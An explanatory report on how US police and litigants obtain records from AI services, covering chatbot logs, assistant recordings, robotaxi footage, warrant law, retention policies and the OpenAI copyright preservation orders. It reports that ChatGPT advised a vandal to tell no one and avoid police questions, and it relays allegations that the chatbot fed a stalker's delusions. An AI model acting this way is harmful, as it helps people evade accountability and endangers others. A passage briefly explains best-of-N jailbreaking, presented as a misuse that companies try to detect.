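# Police Access to Records Held by AI Services: Robotaxi Footage, Chatbot Logs and Assistant Recordings

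## What AI services record and how police can obtain it

Chatbots, voice assistants and driverless taxis keep records of the people who use them, and often of people who just happen to be nearby. Police seek these records as they seek phone bills, emails and security-camera video. They may serve a formal demand on the company that holds the data, or find a copy on a suspect's phone without contacting the company. The main US laws governing this access are the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which limits government searches, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when companies that carry or store communications may hand over their customers' data.

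In August 2026, The Washington Post reported 12 American court cases, criminal and civil, that had cited chatbot conversations in the previous two years. Its reporters found them by searching public records and local news stories. The real number is probably higher, as the technology news site TechSpot noted, because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

One of the 12 began when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported a user to the FBI. In March 2026 Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida, told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and his plan included places she often went, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. The FBI passed the information to local police, who identified the woman and learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous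 messages since their relationship ended. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

Missouri police read a suspect's ChatGPT conversation after he gave them his iPhone and its password, as Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) recounts from police records. Ryan Schaefer, a university student, had damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot in 2025. About ten minutes after leaving the scene, he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT about his chances of arrest. "Is there any way they could know it was me," he asked. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and the court gave him five years of probation and 200 hours of community service.

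Prosecutors in Los Angeles got much less from their logs. They accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire of January 2025. At his trial in 2026 they showed jurors what he had typed into ChatGPT, including a question about whether he could be responsible for a fire that his fallen cigarette had caused. The judge told the jury that the ChatGPT records were not evidence of the central arson claims, according to California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind*. The jury split 10–2 in the defence's favour and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror later said she did not think the logs proved anything (TechSpot, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted the logs to show what sort of man the defendant was, whereas in the Zhou and Schaefer cases the conversation matched something police could check, a set of anonymous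 messages or a row of broken windscreens.

### Who is in the records

A chatbot log contains the user's prompts and uploaded files, the chatbot's replies, and the time of each exchange. The user usually has an account, although some services also answer people who have not signed in. The company that runs the chatbot keeps the log on its servers. On a workplace account, the employer may have access too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives some administrators tools to view chats and files, according to the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*. Other people appear in a log only as the user describes them. Zhou's log, for example, included his ex-girlfriend and her habits, although she had never used the account.

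A voice assistant on a smart speaker such as Amazon's Echo listens for a wake word, then records what follows and sends the audio to the maker's servers. It can also mistake other speech for the wake word and record that. One member of the household normally has the account, but the microphone also picks up partners, children and visitors. In 2019, police sought the Echo recordings of a Florida man charged with murdering his girlfriend. Malwarebytes' *Your AI chats could be used in court* (2026) mentions the case as a forerunner of the chatbot cases.

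A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, films the street because its driving software depends on cameras. The operator keeps some of that footage and may also film the cabin. Passengers have created accounts and agreed to terms of service, but the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around the car have not, and most of them will never learn that the operator has footage of them. Police often request this footage because of something that happened outside the car, so the request resembles one to a shop for its security video.

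When police ask for a record, a company can warn an account holder, who can then hire a lawyer and object, but it has no way to warn a stranger who walked past a camera.

### Content and non-content records

American law and company policy both distinguish the content of communications from non-content records. Content is what a person said, typed, uploaded or received. Anthropic counts both users' prompts and the responses from its services, including Claude, as content. Non-content records are data about the account, including the holder's name, email address and payment details, the internet addresses used to connect, and login times. OpenAI also puts transaction history in this category.

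An officer who has a threatening conversation but no suspect needs non-content records, which may be enough to identify the account holder, while one who has a suspect but no proof wants the conversations. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed non-content data from 307 accounts and content from 84. The Post's finding that disclosures had more than quadrupled in a year is based on the content figure, so the usual summary of it, that OpenAI gave up data from "more than 80 accounts", leaves out most of the people whose details were disclosed.

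Street footage fits neither category well, because nobody in it is communicating with the company.

### The ladder of legal process

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act forbids companies that offer communication or cloud services to the public from voluntarily disclosing their customers' communications, with exceptions that include consent and emergencies. Section 2703 sets out how government agencies can compel disclosure, and requires stronger justification for more sensitive data. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots, but the large developers have built their policies around its categories. The Justice Department has taken the position that section 2702 lets companies freely share aggregate, de-identified non-content data that does not point to any particular customer, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

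The table gives the main kinds of demand, from the weakest to the strongest, with the national security letter set apart at the end.

| Demand | Who approves it | What the agency must show | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | No one outside the agency | Nothing | No data; the company must keep existing records for 90 days, or 180 if the agency renews the request |
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Usually just relevance to an investigation | Name, address, session times, length of service, network address, payment details |
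| Court order under section 2703(d) | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records, such as detailed activity logs |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause, and a particular description of what to search and seize | Content, and everything above |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a terrorism or counter-intelligence investigation | Name, address, length of service and billing records |

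Police can use these procedures in sequence. Suppose they learn of a threat posted under a pseudonym and believe that the person who posted it also discussed it with a chatbot. They first send a preservation request, because the user might delete the conversation or the company might delete it on schedule. A subpoena then gives them the name and payment details behind the account. With those and whatever else they have found, they ask a judge for a warrant to read the conversations. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) likewise requires at least a subpoena before the company releases non-content data and a warrant or its equivalent before it releases content. The request must also identify the account unambiguously and name a time period.

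Company policy on stored communications is stricter than the statute. *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, section 2703 of the U.S. Code, requires police to get a warrant for a communication that has been in electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older communications, and for some material in cloud storage, a subpoena or a 2703(d) order is enough if the government gives the customer notice, which it can delay. Congress set the 180-day limit in 1986, when few people left email on a company's server that long. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the government needs a warrant for the contents of email whatever its age, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since. The 180-day rule is still in the statute. *Relevant Federal Statutes*, guidance for officers from the International Association of Chiefs of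 Police, sets it out and notes that at least one appeals court has ruled on the point.

An officer need not be present when a company carries out a warrant for customer data, so in practice the company's own staff find the account, extract the data and decide what falls within the warrant's terms. A court can narrow or cancel a 2703(d) order if the records are unusually voluminous or compliance would unduly burden the company. Nobody can sue a company for giving information in accordance with a warrant, order or subpoena under the Act. An agency that obtains only non-content records need not tell the customer, which leaves any warning to the company.

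National security demands are not part of this sequence. The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, and often forbids the company to mention it. The letter covers only basic account and billing records. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which a special court reviews in secret, can cover content.

### The Fourth Amendment and the third-party doctrine

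The warrant is at the top of the ladder because of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to conduct a search, and a valid warrant requires probable cause and particularity. Probable cause means that the facts make it fairly likely that police will find evidence of a crime in the place they want to search. Particularity means that the warrant describes that place, and the things police may take, closely enough to keep officers from rummaging. A warrant for one user's ChatGPT conversations in the week of a murder would probably satisfy both requirements, but one for everything that person had ever typed would be open to challenge on particularity.

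All of this depends on whether police have conducted a "search." Since the 1960s courts have usually asked whether the government intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in records they voluntarily give to a business, because they take the risk that the business will disclose them. The Court applied this rule, the third-party doctrine, first to a customer's bank records and then to the phone numbers a person dials. The doctrine is why police can often get such records with a subpoena.

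The Court limited the doctrine in 2018, in *Carpenter v. United States*. Police investigating a string of robberies had used a 2703(d) court order, as the Stored Communications Act allowed, to obtain 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone from his wireless carriers. The Court held that this was a search and that the order was not enough, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* explains. It reasoned mainly that the records gave a detailed picture of Carpenter's movements over months, and that he had not shared them voluntarily in any ordinary sense, because phones report their location automatically and are hard to live without. *Carpenter* established that police can follow the statute and still violate the Constitution, and that a record can keep its constitutional protection even when a company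 holds it. In June 2026, the Court extended this reasoning to a few hours of phone location data from Google, in *Chatrie v. United States*.

Neither case was about chatbots, and there are arguments for and against giving chatbot logs constitutional protection. The arguments against are that a person chooses to type a question into ChatGPT, that nobody needs a chatbot to take part in society the way they need a phone, and that the terms of service say the company stores the conversation. The arguments for are that prompts are communications and not business records, which makes them more like email than a list of dialled numbers, and that they can reveal far more than a map of someone's movements. In *Chatrie* the majority also declined to treat accepting an app's terms as giving up constitutional protection. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a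 Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

One federal judge has rejected a chatbot user's claim to confidentiality, though the question there was attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations between lawyers and clients out of evidence. The FBI arrested Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, on fraud charges in November 2025 and searched his home under a warrant. Agents seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude, in which he had worked through possible defences after learning that he was a target of the investigation. Heppner argued that the privilege protected them. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) disagreed, writing that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner had consulted it of his own accord. Rakoff also found that the conversations were not confidential,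 since Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, trained on them, and might disclose them to government authorities. He allowed that the answer might differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

The Heppner ruling concerns privilege, and the FBI had a warrant, so it did not settle whether police need one to get conversations from a developer. It did not settle the privilege question either. In the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of a person suing without a lawyer as material prepared for litigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026). Whether the Constitution requires a warrant currently has limited practical effect on requests for one person's chats, because OpenAI asks for a warrant before disclosing content anyway. The question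 matters more for non-content records and for demands that search many people's records at once.

### Routes that bypass the developer

In many of the Post's cases, police or opposing lawyers got the conversations from a user's device, and only a handful began with a report from an AI company. Since the Supreme Court decided *Riley v. California* in 2014, police have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest, unless the owner consents, as Schaefer did. "The short answer is that most people consent," Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the Post. Chat apps usually keep the user signed in, so police who search an unlocked phone can read months of conversations that the developer would have released only in response to a warrant.

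Police can also seize the records from a user's home, since a warrant for a house can cover the papers and computers inside it. The FBI got Heppner's conversations this way, without going to Anthropic. If a chatbot is open in a laptop's browser, an officer who is lawfully in the room may read what is already on the screen, and the laptop may also hold saved pages or downloads. But scrolling back through the account's history makes the browser fetch data from the developer's servers, which a warrant for the laptop does not automatically cover.

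Users also publish conversations themselves. Chatbots commonly let users share a conversation through a link, and anyone with the link, including police, can read it. In the summer of 2025, shared ChatGPT conversations began appearing in Google results, and OpenAI removed the option that had made them searchable.

Civil lawsuits can also give police access to AI records. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and once those documents are in a court file, police can often read them like anyone else. In a Michigan employment dispute, a tire salesman accused of taking customers to a rival had asked ChatGPT whether deleted Yahoo emails could still be recovered, including by subpoena. His former employer presented the question as a sign that he had tried to hide evidence, and the judge ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

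A developer's policy on warrants has no effect on any of these routes, because the company receives no request that it could contest. It also cannot warn the user or include the disclosure in its published figures. It can still influence how much police can find, for instance by deciding how long old conversations stay visible in the app and whether opening them requires logging in again.

### One log, several uses

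The Schaefer transcript helped police close a vandalism case, and it also embarrassed OpenAI. After Schaefer admitted the damage, ChatGPT told him that it was serious, then offered "damage control." It advised him to tell no one and stay away from the scene, and said he need not explain himself if police came to the door. Because a chat log includes the chatbot's replies as well as the user's admissions, investigators can use it to examine the conduct of both.

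Phoenix Ikner is accused of opening fire at Florida State University in 2025, killing two people and injuring six. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed was the suspect's and gave the information to police on its own initiative. In April 2026, after prosecutors had reviewed the chat logs, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. OpenAI replied in a statement printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

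Private plaintiffs also seek these records. A woman in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions, and a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). She alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed it the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). If that is right, the log is evidence of both what the company knew and what the man intended. OpenAI was similarly criticized after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because it had banned the suspect's account without telling the police.

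Logs also expose people who have done nothing wrong. A teenager identified in court records as R.K.C. sued four social media companies over addiction. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history and found that he had asked it to explain a remark his father made about a million-dollar settlement. His own lawyer said that the messages made no difference to the outcome, and that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a parent or a therapist.

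People who know this may stop confiding in chatbots. After the Heppner ruling, American lawyers began warning clients not to discuss their cases with chatbots, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with chatbots deserve stronger legal protection because people discuss sensitive matters in them. The warnings reflect lawyers' fears and don't show how many users have changed their habits. Some of those harmed would be people with an urgent reason to ask, such as someone who wants to know whether a partner's behaviour is abuse, or whether a medicine they took is illegal where they live.

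A developer cannot serve all of these interests with one rule. Keeping everything means police can solve more crimes and injured people can find out how the product responded to their attacker, but what every user has confided could then be obtained through a warrant or lawsuit, or exposed in a data breach. Deleting records early protects users from this but destroys evidence that could convict a stalker, clear a suspect or show that the company's safety staff made a mistake.

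## Deciding what to keep and for how long

A warrant compels a company to hand over records it has, but police cannot use one to get a conversation that the company has erased or never stored. The retention period, meaning how long a company stores a kind of record before deleting it, therefore determines in advance much of what police can learn from chats, speaker recordings and street footage.

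Some of OpenAI's business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI processes a prompt, returns the answer and stores neither. In May 2025 a court ordered the company to stop deleting conversations, even those that users had asked it to delete. The order had no effect on the zero-retention customers, as OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains: "Because it is not stored, this court order doesn't affect that data."

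A company has to choose its retention periods in advance. Once it receives a preservation request or a warrant, or can foresee a lawsuit, deleting the relevant records may amount to destroying evidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep ordinary chats until the user deletes them, and both promise to erase a deleted chat from their systems within 30 days. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the rules for ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers personal Claude accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers business accounts. The API in the table is what other companies use to build products on the models.

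| Kind of record | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them or a workplace policy removes them | Until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Temporary or "incognito" chats | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes | Up to 30 days on business accounts, longer if flagged |
| Chats used for training | No period stated; a copy already separated from the account can survive deletion | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
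| Chats flagged for misuse | No period stated; longer than 30 days where security or the law requires it | Up to 2 years |
| Safety-classifier scores | No period stated | Up to 7 years |
| Business API traffic | 30 days | 30 days |
| Business traffic under zero retention | Nothing, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | Nothing, but the strongest models normally require 30 days |

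Anthropic publishes how long it may keep the text and score of a Claude chat flagged by a safety classifier, an automated system that scores messages for signs of misuse. OpenAI says only that it may hold a deleted ChatGPT chat longer "for security or legal obligations". OpenAI's actual periods may well be shorter than Anthropic's, but its users have no way to tell.

Deleting a chat also removes less than many people expect. A file that a ChatGPT user has saved from the chat to the separate Library stays there until the user deletes it too. If a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, Anthropic can keep the associated data for five years. The five-year period for training data dates from 2025, when Anthropic asked existing users to choose by October 8 whether to allow training on their chats. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training runs, but does not remove it from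 a run already under way or a model already trained.

### What police would find after 60 days

Suppose someone has ten conversations a day with a chatbot for two years, then commits a crime and keeps chatting at the same rate. At the time of the crime, a company that stores conversations indefinitely holds 7,300 of them, and one that deletes each conversation after 30 days holds 300. Police serve a warrant 60 days after the crime. They mainly want the 300 conversations from the month before it, when any planning would have taken place.

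| Company's rule | Police action before the warrant | Chats held on day 60 | Of these, from the month before the crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep until the user deletes | None | 7,900 | 300 |
| Delete after 30 days | None | 300 | 0 |
| Delete after 30 days | Preservation request on day 10 | 600 | 200 |
| Delete after 30 days | Preservation request on day 40 | 500 | 0 |
| Keep until the user deletes; user deletes everything on the day of the crime | None | 600 | 0 |
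| Keep until the user deletes; user deletes everything on the day of the crime | Preservation request on day 10 | Up to 7,900 | Up to 300 |

If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, a preservation request that arrives 10 days after a crime saves those from the 20 days before the crime and the 10 days after it. The request does not cover later conversations, so by day 60 after the crime the company has erased those from days 10 to 30 and still has the most recent month. In general, with a limit of *L* days and a request *t* days after the crime, police save *L* − *t* days of conversations from before the crime. Once *t* reaches *L*, they save nothing from before the crime, and a victim of fraud or stalking may easily take longer than a month to go to the police.

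The last two rows are close to the current rule for ordinary ChatGPT and Claude accounts. A criminal who deletes their chats gets roughly the protection of a 30-day limit, and one who doesn't gets none. The sixth row includes "up to" because the companies promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, so some copies may be gone by day 10.

A short limit would also encourage police to send more preservation requests. These requests take almost no effort, so officers who know that the data will be deleted in a month have good reason to send one for each person they can think of. The company would then hold preserved copies of data about people whom police never charge.

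If a classifier had flagged five of the conversations before the crime, Anthropic could keep those five under its two-year rule after the rest had expired. They would probably be the ones police most wanted.

### Why companies keep conversations

The main safety argument for keeping records is that some abuse can't be detected from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Seeing hundreds of these requests together makes the attack plain to a reviewer, who would see only a strange prompt in a single attempt. Espionage and extortion campaigns can look just as harmless one request at a time, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the case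 of a thief using a company's stolen login.

Neither developer has published figures on how many abusers it caught only because it had stored the text. But OpenAI also says that some serious risks show up only across several interactions, even though it was selling zero retention to the same customers and had a commercial reason to play the problem down. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

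The misuse argument justifies storing chats for weeks much better than for years. Anthropic keeps unflagged traffic for 30 days on its most capable models, where it worries most about misuse. A developer that keeps unflagged chats longer needs another reason.

A chatbot company has several reasons to keep conversations. Users like to reopen them, and memory features, which let a chatbot use what a user told it earlier, need a record of what was said. Companies can also use conversations to train models, and Anthropic justified its five-year retention period by the needs of model development and safety work. Investigators and injured people can examine a chatbot's conduct only if its logs survive, as they did in the Ikner and stalking cases. Logs can also help the company in court. In the copyright litigation described below, the judges found that conversations containing none of the plaintiffs'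 articles might support OpenAI's defence.

### Why companies delete them

Early deletion limits how much a warrant or a data breach can expose. In the example above, a warrant with a loose time limit could reach 7,900 conversations under one rule and 300 under the other.

A large archive also makes bulk requests possible. If police want to know who asked a chatbot about a certain poison last spring, the company can answer only if it has kept every user's chats from that time. Google gave up the ability to answer similar requests about people's whereabouts when it moved users' location history from its servers to their phones.

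Most users will never interest the police, and for them the main benefit of long storage is having their chat history. A company could offer that benefit and still set a default expiry date that users can switch off. Under their consumer rules, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both keep chats unless the user acts. Few people go back and delete two years of conversations, so the default largely determines how much police can find.

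### Keeping only part of the record

A developer can keep selected parts of the text, a summary of it, or a version that its staff cannot read or cannot connect to a person, instead of storing everything or nothing.

A company can keep only flagged content. Anthropic's business API works roughly this way, deleting unflagged traffic after 30 days and keeping flagged traffic for up to two years. This protects most users well, but if staff discover in June a new kind of attack that the classifiers missed in March, they cannot go back to see who used it. Classifiers also make mistakes, and a crime novelist, or a woman describing her partner's threats, may end up with the longest-stored chats in the system. At Anthropic, an automated flag is enough to trigger the longer period. Police lose less from this policy than the volume of deleted data suggests, because the text that looked most like wrongdoing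 is kept.

**Keeping scores without text.** Anthropic may keep classifier scores for seven years, five years longer than the flagged conversations behind them. A run of high scores lets the company recognise a repeat offender and close the account. But once the conversations are deleted, nobody can explain the scores or check whether they were right, for example when a user appeals against a ban in year four. Police could also request the scores, and American law is unclear about what legal process they would need. A score is not something the user said, which suggests that it is a non-content record, available through weaker process than a warrant. But a high score for violent threats reveals a good deal about what the user said.

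**Separating identity from text.** The company removes names and account details but keeps the words. Researchers can still use the text to study how people misuse the model and to train better classifiers. This does little for day-to-day enforcement, because staff cannot ban anyone over a conversation they can't trace to an account. The separation is never complete, because people type their own names, employers, illnesses and street addresses into chatbots. A company can remove those too, but that makes the remaining text less useful. In the copyright case, the publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted its logs so heavily that they became "unusable".

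A company can process chatbot conversations in ways that prevent its staff from reading them. Encrypted messaging apps can lock out their makers because only the people talking need to read the messages. A chatbot's model, however, normally runs on the company's computers and needs readable text for at least a moment. One solution is to run the model on the user's own device, which anyone with a good enough computer can already do with an open-weight model, one whose files are free to download. The developer then receives nothing, so it has nothing to give police, but it also cannot detect misuse. Another solution is to run the model on sealed servers that discard each request after answering it and that the operator's own staff cannot inspect, as Apple has done since 2024 with Private Cloud Compute.

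Large business customers now have a third choice, which came out of a disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its strongest models, even from customers who had zero-retention agreements. By default no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations, but a few approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. Banks and other regulated companies found even this hard to accept. In August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention and look for patterns of misuse by another method. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two policies.

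OpenAI's method, Private Safety Processing, keeps conversations on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across related interactions. When it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert, while the customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the conversation with OpenAI. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider release in September. Anthropic then announced a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. Conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account, and flags go straight to the customer's security staff. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the 30-day rule, eligible customers may use some of them with zero retention until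 the new system is ready.

These designs keep most of the ability to spot patterns, but the developer can no longer have a person check what the software found. That is tolerable when the customer is a bank with its own investigators. It would work badly if the customer were the abuser, such as a front company that had bought access to write malware, because Anthropic's alerts would go to the culprit. The same problem is an obstacle to a version for the public, because with a personal account the suspect would hold the key and receive the alert.

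The conversations still exist, but someone else holds them, so an officer who wants a bank employee's chats would have to ask the bank. The Stored Communications Act forbids voluntary disclosure only by companies that serve the public, so an employer could probably hand over its own staff's logs without a warrant if it chose to. The promise also restricts people more than software. OpenAI's software still scans the conversations, which are protected because it reports only a category and a severity. No court appears to have decided whether a judge could order a developer to make such software report more.

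### The court order that suspended deletion

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models. Other publishers brought similar suits. The plaintiffs also wanted to prove that ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence for that was in the conversations of users who were not involved in the case.

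In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting those conversations. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, at first refused to make the company preserve everything. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users had asked it to delete, or make them anonymous. OpenAI resisted what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

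On May 13 Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI had not said whether it would save any of the deleted material without a court order, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that there was a lot of it. On May 16 she refused to reconsider the order.

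OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people and that nothing in the evidence justified it. Stein left the order in place on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). Some probably did, but that is little evidence of how many. People also delete chats about their health, their marriages and their jobs, and the order covered those chats too.

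The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API customers. At a hearing on May 27, Wang clarified that the Enterprise version was exempt. For the other customers, OpenAI could no longer keep its promise to delete chats within 30 days. When a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from the screen, but OpenAI moved a copy to a separate store controlled by a small legal and security team.

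The publishers and OpenAI agreed to end the arrangement. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving chats from accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains named by the publishers, most of them small news sites, wherever the users are.

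OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025. The order came in May, but chats deleted in mid-April would still have been waiting to be erased then, which probably explains the earlier month. The company says it can use the data only to meet legal obligations. A search warrant is one, so police could presumably still ask for a ChatGPT conversation that someone they are investigating deleted in the summer of 2025.

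A company may have to break its promise to delete records if a court orders it to keep them, and that order may come in a dispute between other people. Users were not parties to the copyright case, and most could have learned of the order only from the news or from OpenAI. European privacy law did not keep their chats out of the preserved data in May, though it may have helped get them out in September. OpenAI's retention page now lists the exception for legal obligations next to its 30-day deletion promise.

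### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read conversations from the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. In July 2025 they asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, stripped of identifying details, and the publishers accepted. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026).

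In its brief against that ruling, OpenAI (2025) wrote that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the claim that ChatGPT copied articles, and said the publishers conceded this. That would mean fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million were relevant to the claim. But OpenAI was also claiming fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, and the judges reasoned that a conversation with no copied text might help show how people normally use ChatGPT. OpenAI's proposal also had a practical problem, because if the company wrote and ran the search, the publishers would have no independent way to tell what it had missed.

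Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. He relied on the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the lawyers could use the material. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secret wiretaps, but Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. His reasoning resembles the third-party doctrine, although he was deciding what one company must give another in a civil suit, not what police may take without a warrant.

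Two months later Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million, again after removing identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

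In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for failing to keep users' conversations. In their motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the company deleted billions of chats or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to tell the jury this. They also allege that OpenAI misled the court in May 2025 when it said it had no system for finding specific content in a large set of logs, a claim they say one of its own witnesses later contradicted under oath. If they are right, OpenAI can search its users' conversations for sentences from a newspaper, and could do the same for a phrase that interests the police.

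OpenAI replied in August that the publishers had misrepresented events and were complaining about routine conduct in a hard-fought case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The publishers' sanctions motion shows the legal risk of deleting chats, which a developer has to weigh against the privacy risk of storing them. A firm that has deleted chats on a fixed schedule since long before anyone sued can point to that schedule, but a firm that shortens its retention period after the first complaint arrives will have to persuade a judge that it did so for its users' benefit.

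## Answering a warrant for one person's chatbot records

In the simplest police demand, an officer already has a suspect, knows the email address on the suspect's chatbot account and wants the conversations. The company's staff must decide whether the demand is genuine, whether it is legally sufficient for the data requested, and how much to hand over. OpenAI's policy, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers most of these decisions, in more detail than the policies of Anthropic or xAI, which makes Grok (OpenAI, 2026).

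### Checking who is asking

OpenAI accepts government requests only through a website run by an outside company, Kodex. The officer uploads the warrant or subpoena and gives the name and contact details of the person authorized to serve it. xAI, whose page for police now carries the name SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, has its own portal and warns officers to expect a slower answer if they use another route. Requests to xAI must be on official letterhead or a form prescribed by law, and must be signed by someone with the power to issue compulsory orders.

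Anthropic takes requests by email. The details it asks for in *Law Enforcement Requests* include the agency's address, a contact person's phone number and official email address, and a copy of the warrant or subpoena. If the case began with a report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States, the officer should add the report number.

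The main risk at this point is an impostor. People with hacked police email accounts have obtained customer data from large technology companies, so a request from an official address may not come from an officer. A portal helps because the operator can check an officer once and tie later requests to the same login, but a thief can steal that login too. Staff can also call the agency on a number they have looked up themselves, or ask the court's clerk whether the judge signed the warrant. An hour of checking is justified because a stalker would learn far more from a former partner's chat history than from a phone bill.

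### Matching the process to the data

OpenAI requires a warrant for content. Most data is easy to classify under this rule, but the policy leaves unclear cases to the company's staff. ChatGPT titles each conversation based on what the user typed, so a list of titles looks like an index but may include "Symptoms of early miscarriage". The titles are therefore content, as are the notes about a user that the memory feature saves. The times at which someone opened the app are non-content, but an officer who wants a minute-by-minute log covering six months should still get a 2703(d) order.

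Anthropic and xAI do not publish a separate rule for content. Anthropic promises to disclose user data only under valid legal process and gives subpoenas and warrants as examples, but does not explain which applies to which kind of data. xAI refers to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI (xAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How police submit a request | Kodex portal | Email | Its own portal |
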